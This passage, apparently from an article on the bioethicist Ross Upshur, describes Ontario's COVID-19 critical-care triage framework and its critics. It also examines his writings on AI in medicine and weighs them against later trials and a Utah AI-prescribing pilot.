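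The framework first asks whether a patient needs critical care at all, for example because of failing lungs or blood pressure that an ordinary ward can't manage. Two physicians then estimate the patient's chance of dying within 12 months of becoming critically ill. How low that estimate has to be depends on how bad the shortage is:

| Triage level | Patients with priority for critical care |
|---|---|
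| 1 | Estimated risk of death below 80% |
| 2 | Estimated risk of death below 50% |
| 3 | Estimated risk of death below 30% |

If four patients had estimated risks of 20%, 45%, 70% and 85%, only the patient at 85% would lose priority at level 1. The patient at 70% would also lose it at level 2, and the patient at 45% at level 3. Doctors would not rank patients within a band. If one bed came free and two patients had similar prospects, the choice between them would be random.

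The same thresholds apply to people already in intensive care. At level 1, doctors would begin to withdraw life support from patients with a risk above 80%, starting with those who were getting worse and choosing the order within each group at random. Ontario law requires consent to withdraw life support, so the government would have had to change or suspend that requirement. Disability groups feared an emergency order that let doctors act without consent or independent oversight.

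Downar and colleagues included several safeguards. A regional authority, not a single hospital, would start triage, and only after hospitals had moved patients to wherever there was room. If the two physicians disagreed about a patient, they would use the more hopeful estimate. They were not to consider quality of life, income or a patient's need for disability-related help, and anyone refused critical care would still get other treatment. The appeal process is the weakest safeguard. Downar and colleagues call it a critical requirement but concede that a meaningful process is hard to imagine during a major surge.

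The revisions did not satisfy everyone. In its *Letter to the Minister of Health on Bioethics Table recommendations* (2020), the Ontario Human Rights Commission praised the consultations but asked the ministry to exclude the frailty scale and to count only the risk of death in the first weeks. Under a 12-month limit, a patient who would probably survive COVID-19 could lose a ventilator because of another illness. The commission pointed out that relatively few deaths occur between six and twelve months, which is a good reason to shorten the limit to six months but a weaker reason to shorten it to a few weeks. Odell, a disability advocate interviewed by Global News, doubted that doctors could predict whether a patient would survive a year.

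In January 2021, the province's critical care command centre sent hospitals a separate document that drew heavily on the table's work. The document still used the frailty scale in some situations, according to the AODA Alliance's *We publicly post new secret Ford government directions to Ontario hospitals*. The alliance, which campaigns for accessibility, also argued that only legislation could authorise such decisions.

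Defenders of the rule replied in Hospital News' *Triage in critical care* that nobody would lose access because of a disability, since the risk of death was the only criterion. This is true of the rule as written, but it does not fully answer the objection, because disability can still affect the estimate of risk. Downar and colleagues accept that any triage based on prognosis may deepen existing inequalities, since poverty and racism make people more likely to have illnesses that worsen their prognosis.

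They considered two alternatives. One was to ignore prognosis and use a lottery or first come, first served. They thought more people might die that way, and that first come, first served would favour people who live near big hospitals and trust them. The other was to give disadvantaged groups extra priority, but they knew of no accepted way to compare one person's disadvantages with another's. They put more hope in preventing infections with vaccines, protective equipment and paid sick leave for the people most at risk.

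Their case against first come, first served is fairly strong. Their answer to the complaint about process is weaker, and the table largely conceded the complaint. In *Critical Care Triage for Major Surge in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), the Ontario COVID-19 Bioethics Table told the government not to treat the framework as "complete or morally legitimate" until it had published the documents, consulted the public and obtained an independent legal review, among other steps. Several members would not endorse the approach without these steps. Ontario never had to use the framework. Quebec and Israel adopted modified versions of the initial framework but, as far as those who wrote it know, never used them.

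### Clinical public health

Upshur's main university post during these years was at the Dalla Lana School of Public Health. The school grew rapidly after SARS and is now Canada's largest school of public health, according to the University of Toronto's *Associate Director, Centre for Global Health* (2026). Upshur became head of its Clinical Public Health Division in 2013, and the university also lists him as the Dalla Lana Chair in Clinical Public Health.

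Clinical public health combines the care of individual patients with the care of populations. If several children from one apartment block have bad asthma, for example three of them, their family doctor will treat each child, while a public health physician may want to inspect the block for mould. The division brings the two kinds of doctor together for teaching and research, and Upshur had trained as both.

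He may no longer be its head. The Dalla Lana Faculty of Public Health listed the headship on his profile in June 2026 but not in August, when another University of Toronto page still gave it as "2013 - present". That summer the family medicine department also advertised for a head of clinical public health, a five-year post taking half a day a week, with applications due by 18 September. The University of Toronto's *Division Head of Clinical Public Health Job Description* (2026) places the post in that department, so it may not be exactly the job Upshur held at the public health school. Still, the advertisement and the changed profile suggest that he had stepped down or was about to.

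*Ross E. Upshur*, from the Collaborative Centre for Climate, Health & Sustainable Care, lists his other posts as associate director of the centre, co-chair of the WHO's ethics and governance working group, chair of the ethics committee of the College of Family Physicians of Canada, and special adviser to the ethics review board of Doctors Without Borders. It gives his research interests as ethics, the theory of knowledge, clinical medicine and public health, applied to climate change, pandemics and AI.

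## How Upshur came to write on AI in medicine, and what the writings argue

The earliest dated record of Upshur's work on AI is a grant that ran from November 2017 to October 2018. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the federal health research funder, gave CAD 20,000 for a meeting to plan research on AI and global health ethics, according to McMaster University's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Health Ethics*.

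Upshur's article on clinical judgement and big data comes from the same period. He wrote it with Benjamin Chin-Yee, who by 2020 was a resident physician in Toronto. It appeared in a journal's June 2018 issue, but Upshur's 2019 reading list dates it to 2017, probably because the journal published it online first. Chin-Yee and Upshur contrasted mathematical reasoning from data with an approach that relies on the patient's story and the doctor's character and experience, and argued that doctors need both.

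The JCB, which Upshur no longer directed, took up the subject too. In June 2018 it held a symposium where he and Jennifer Gibson, the centre's director, gave the opening address, according to the Joint Centre for Bioethics' *Ethics and AI for Good Health Symposium Report* (2018). The grant may have paid for this meeting, since the dates and subject fit. Gibson founded the centre's Ethics and AI for Good Health programme, according to the Vector Institute's *Jennifer Gibson*.

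In March 2019 the charity AMS Healthcare became the programme's partner. Its gift supported work on AI and "the future of caring", as Bodnar (2019) reported in *U of T's leading bioethics centre to design ethical artificial intelligence*. The programme's other themes were public trust, governance, and equity and the digital divide. AMS also sponsored Upshur's May 2019 briefing for family doctors and a longer report on clinical judgement that he wrote with Chin-Yee.

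CIHR then made two more grants, both for public health. McMaster University's *The 'Collaboration on AI for the Public's Health'* lists the first as CAD 24,320 for the year from May 2019. McMaster's *AI for public health (AI4PH)* lists the second as CAD 376,750 for October 2019 to September 2024. The second grant paid for a summer institute that trains researchers in equitable AI. CIHR's *Building Equitable AI for Public Health* reports that grant as $525,000, and it is not clear why the figures differ. McMaster lists Upshur as a contributor to all three grants, so he may not have led any of them.

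Upshur (2019) said in the May briefing, *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and the potential impacts on the practice of Family Medicine*, that he had drawn on a CIHR-funded study of ethical issues in AI, but he did not name the study. One candidate is *Artificial intelligence for good health*, a literature review by Murphy, Di Ruggiero and colleagues (2021) that Upshur co-authored, because the team had finished its searches in 2018. However, the review's funding statement lists only a JCB fund, which paid the trainees. The most likely match is therefore the 2017–18 meeting grant, the only one of the three CIHR grants that began before May 2019, although it was for a meeting rather than a study.

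### Three problems

In *Three Problems with Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Chin-Yee and Upshur, 2019), the two doctors turned to the philosophical assumptions behind medical AI, which they thought its enthusiasts rarely examined.

The first problem is theory-ladenness, meaning that data depend on prior decisions about what to measure and how to classify it. If a hospital adopts a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, it will record more heart attacks the next year, even if its patients are no sicker. A model trained on those records learns the hospital's definition of a heart attack along with the disease. Adding more records doesn't help if they all use the same definition. This resembles Gadamer's point that people always begin with judgements they have already made.

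The second problem is that algorithms can be unreliable and hard to interpret. Chin-Yee and Upshur (2020) gave examples in *L'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur le jugement clinique*, the French version of their report for AMS. An image-reading program may change its answer because a scan is slightly rotated, which an experienced radiologist would notice and allow for. A program that predicts deaths from one hospital's past records may do worse at another hospital, or on the same hospital's future patients. Doctors may not be able to see why, because many of these programs are opaque, meaning that users cannot follow how they get from input to output.

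The third problem is that numbers cannot fully capture human experience. Two patients may both rate the pain in their hands at 7 out of 10. One is a retired man who has had arthritis for years and knows what to expect, and the other is a violinist who is afraid of losing her work. They would look the same in a database that contains only their scores.

Newer technology has affected this third argument differently from the others. A patient can now describe the fear and the violin to a language model in ordinary words, so a program no longer has to work from the score alone. Neither the model nor the doctor has felt this patient's pain, and the doctor has to understand it from what she says and does. Chin-Yee and Upshur could answer that the model has never been in pain at all. A doctor's own experience of pain and fear probably helps, though it is hard to say how much.

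### Accuracy or explanation

The philosopher Alex John London challenged the demand for explanation in a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions. He pointed out that doctors already use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Because medical theories are so often incomplete or wrong, London thought it could matter more to verify that a system is accurate than to explain how it reaches its answers. He would limit each system to the tasks researchers had tested it on. The bypass operation for stroke supports London's main point, since it failed even though surgeons could explain convincingly why it should work.

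In their report for AMS, Chin-Yee and Upshur considered a related defence of opaque models, that a doctor's intuition is also a black box. They replied that doctors, unlike machines so far, have an ethical duty to give reasons for their decisions and are answerable for them. That is true, but a doctor who follows a well-tested model can give the reason that it was right in 95 of 100 similar cases. Doctors give a similar reason when they prescribe a drug because of a trial.

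An explanation can even make decisions worse. A model might be right about 950 of 1,000 patients. If a doctor reads its explanations and overrules it 60 times, correcting 20 mistakes but changing 40 right answers to wrong ones, 930 decisions will be correct, 20 fewer than if the doctor had accepted all the model's answers.

But accuracy on past records can also mislead. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital data that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules. The testing London requires would catch such an error only if it resembled the way doctors would use the model.

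The dispute has continued. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, accepted that opaque models have produced accurate and reliable diagnoses, and asked when doctors are justified in using them. *Response*, a more recent reply to two philosophers who had tried to establish grounds for trusting medical AI, argues that they mischaracterised both machine learning and ordinary statistics.

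### Advice to family doctors

Upshur wrote the May 2019 briefing for the annual forum of the College of Family Physicians of Canada. He wanted the profession's leaders to act before companies and governments made the decisions for them. He did not argue that AI was good or bad for family medicine, and thought nobody could predict its effects with any certainty.

Upshur mainly compared the new information technologies with drugs. Over many years, regulators and researchers had developed ways to check that a new drug is safe and effective, but he wrote that the technologies had no such requirements or agreed standards. He also noted how much influence drug companies had gained over doctors, and expected technology companies to seek the same, partly because family doctors hold valuable data about their patients.

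That overstated the lack of regulation. According to his own later report with Chin-Yee, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved software to detect diabetic eye disease and to find strokes on brain scans. Upshur's claim was more accurate for health apps and wearable devices, which people could use without such approval.

The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a drug stays the same after approval, while a company can update its software and a clinic's patients can change. One trial before approval may therefore not be enough. Upshur recommended 20 questions that Sebastian Vollmer and colleagues had drawn up for judging medical AI, including whether anyone regularly reassesses the model after its introduction.

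Upshur wanted evidence from family medicine itself that patients benefit. He expected companies to offer proxy measures instead. For example, a company might show that people with diabetes who use its app check their blood sugar more often, without showing that they have fewer complications. He cited electronic medical records as a warning. Their promoters had said the records would ease doctors' work, but many doctors ended up spending more time at a screen and less with patients.

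He thought AI was unlikely to replace physicians. He mentioned technical barriers without describing them, and put more weight on a moral one. He wrote that machines lack "the willingness to accept responsibility for the care of another human" and that they can freeze, crash or be switched off.

The remark about crashing is a weak argument, since doctors also fall ill and retire. The point about responsibility is better, but it does not settle how much of the work a machine may do. A doctor can take responsibility for a program's diagnosis, as doctors already do for laboratory results. A company can be liable for compensation when its product harms someone, but that does not mean anyone there has undertaken to look after the patient.

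Some trainees still see the matter much as Upshur did. In the interview study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most of the German general practice trainees found it ethically acceptable to use language models as support. One called AI a tool without morals of its own and said ethics "stays completely with us".

### Predicting a death and explaining it

The report on clinical judgement gives a more detailed example of the work Upshur thought would remain for doctors. Researchers at Stanford had trained a model on electronic records to predict which hospital patients would die within three to twelve months. They used it to recommend patients for palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness.

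Chin-Yee and Upshur accepted that such a tool could be useful if researchers had tested it well enough. But they distinguished prediction, which estimates an outcome, from prognostication, an older idea they traced to Hippocrates. A doctor who prognosticates helps patients make sense of where their illness is going, in light of their past and present lives, and returns to the subject as things change.

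Suppose the model gives a woman with heart failure a 70% chance of dying within a year. Her doctor still has to judge whether to raise this now, whether she wants a number, and how to explain that 30 of every 100 such patients will live longer. If she mainly wants to visit her sister abroad, they may plan her treatment around the trip. Another patient with the same risk may want every treatment available. Chin-Yee and Upshur thought no algorithm would settle such questions and that doctors learn to handle them through "practical wisdom", the ability to work out what is best in a particular situation.

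The example shows that a prediction is only part of the job, but it doesn't show that a doctor has to do the rest. In the 2019 briefing, Upshur himself had quoted a suggestion, from a paper about a survey of British general practitioners, that nurse practitioners or a new occupation of "medical empathizers" might take over the humane side of care.

Machines may take over some of it too. *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* (Alohali, Almusaeeb and colleagues, 2025) reports the result in its title, which is evidence against assuming that machines can't communicate well. It is weaker evidence about the conversation with the woman with heart failure, which may go on for months.

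AMS's summary, *The impact of artificial intelligence on clinical judgment*, presents the report's conclusion as a forecast that AI will probably support physicians' judgement rather than replace it. Chin-Yee and Upshur based this conclusion partly on the tools of the time, nearly all of which did narrow tasks. They also valued being able to question a result. A doctor surprised by a scan report can phone the radiologist, who may read the scan differently after hearing more about the patient. Doctors can also question a language model, but its explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

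### What the ethics literature left out

For the 2021 review, Murphy and colleagues searched eight databases for work on AI, health and ethics published before late April 2018. They also looked for reports from governments, think tanks and other organisations. After removing duplicates, they had 12,722 records. Two reviewers independently checked each one against the team's criteria, and 103 remained, including 81 peer-reviewed articles.

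Forty-eight of the 103 discussed care robots, 36 discussed diagnosis and 16 discussed precision medicine, which tailors treatment to a person's genes and other characteristics. The common concerns were privacy, trust, responsibility and bias. In one privacy case, a British hospital trust gave the company DeepMind identifiable data on 1.6 million patients for a kidney-injury app, and critics asked whether the app needed so much data.

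The team found very little on public health or poorer countries, and only six of the publications had a first author from a low- or middle-income country. Few writers had asked the people they were worried about for their views. Philosophers objected that care robots deceive old people, but in one study participants in aged care said they would prefer a robot to a human carer.

Murphy and colleagues recommended "cautious optimism". Their search was nearly three years old when the review appeared, and it covered only publications in English, so it may have missed some of the work from poorer countries that they reported was lacking. The gap in public health matters because researchers expect a lot from AI there. Sparrow and Hatherley (2025), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, named public health and genomics as fields where AI has enormous potential as a research tool. Some work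 on poorer countries has followed, including *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health* (2024), which reports on a meeting about the subject in Cape Town in November 2022.

### A warmer paper in 2024

Upshur's most recent paper on AI appears to be *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Reducing Uncertainty in Medicine*, published in November 2024 with Alli, Hossain and other colleagues. It divides uncertainty into a reducible kind, which new knowledge can remove, and an irreducible kind. Upshur and his coauthors thought AI could reduce the first kind by gathering information, making up for gaps in a doctor's skill and countering the doctor's biases. They cited a triage tool that was 27% more accurate than the average nurse.

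Their main example of irreducible uncertainty is applying findings about a group to one person, a problem Upshur had long raised about trials. AI may sort people into narrower groups, for example by combining data on their genes and habits, but it will never make any one person's outcome certain.

The tone is warmer than in 2019. Alli and colleagues wrote of "powerful solutions" and regretted that doctors were resisting the tools. They also praised AI for being "data-driven rather than assumption-driven", which is hard to reconcile with the first of the three problems. A model of depression that learns from medical records still depends on earlier doctors' decisions about who was depressed. Alli and colleagues did warn of racial bias in the data, so they did not think data were neutral.

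This may be weak evidence that Upshur had changed his mind. Alli and Hossain wrote the first draft, and Upshur was one of two senior authors who revised it. The tools had also improved since his earlier papers, and ChatGPT had appeared.

### The 2019 claims in 2026

Upshur's complaint that few rigorous studies had measured outcomes that matter to patients is less true now. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists read some mammograms with help from AI. The researchers reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Finding more cancers does not by itself show that fewer women will die of them.

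The evidence from primary care is more limited. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 visits and published the results in 2025. Clinicians with an AI tool checking their work made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their patients did not report significantly better outcomes, so the clearest benefit was still on a proxy measure, as Upshur had expected.

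Regulation has also grown, and by 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. Many reached the market without a trial showing that patients did better, so Upshur's comparison with drugs is still somewhat persuasive.

Upshur's example of AI in primary care did not last in its original form. In 2019 over 41,000 people were enrolled in GP at Hand, a British service run by the company Babylon. Babylon collapsed in 2023, and another company, eMed, bought its British business. The failure was financial and is little evidence of whether the technology worked. GP at Hand also relied on human doctors, whom patients consulted by phone or in person. Babylon had published a study in which its program did about as well as doctors at diagnosis, and Upshur had recommended the study to his readers to sharpen their critical appraisal skills.

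AI can now do some of doctors' work without a doctor, though it has not replaced them. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions for the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

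Chin-Yee and Upshur had written that every clinical AI tool then in use needed human interpretation before it could contribute to a patient's care, and they expected this to continue. In Utah's acne pilot, this stops being true at the 101st patient. Acne is a mild condition and a narrow test, and nothing in the pilot suggests that an AI could run a family practice. But after the 500th patient, some people will receive a prescription without any doctor ever looking at their case, and it is hard to say who has accepted responsibility for them in Upshur's sense.
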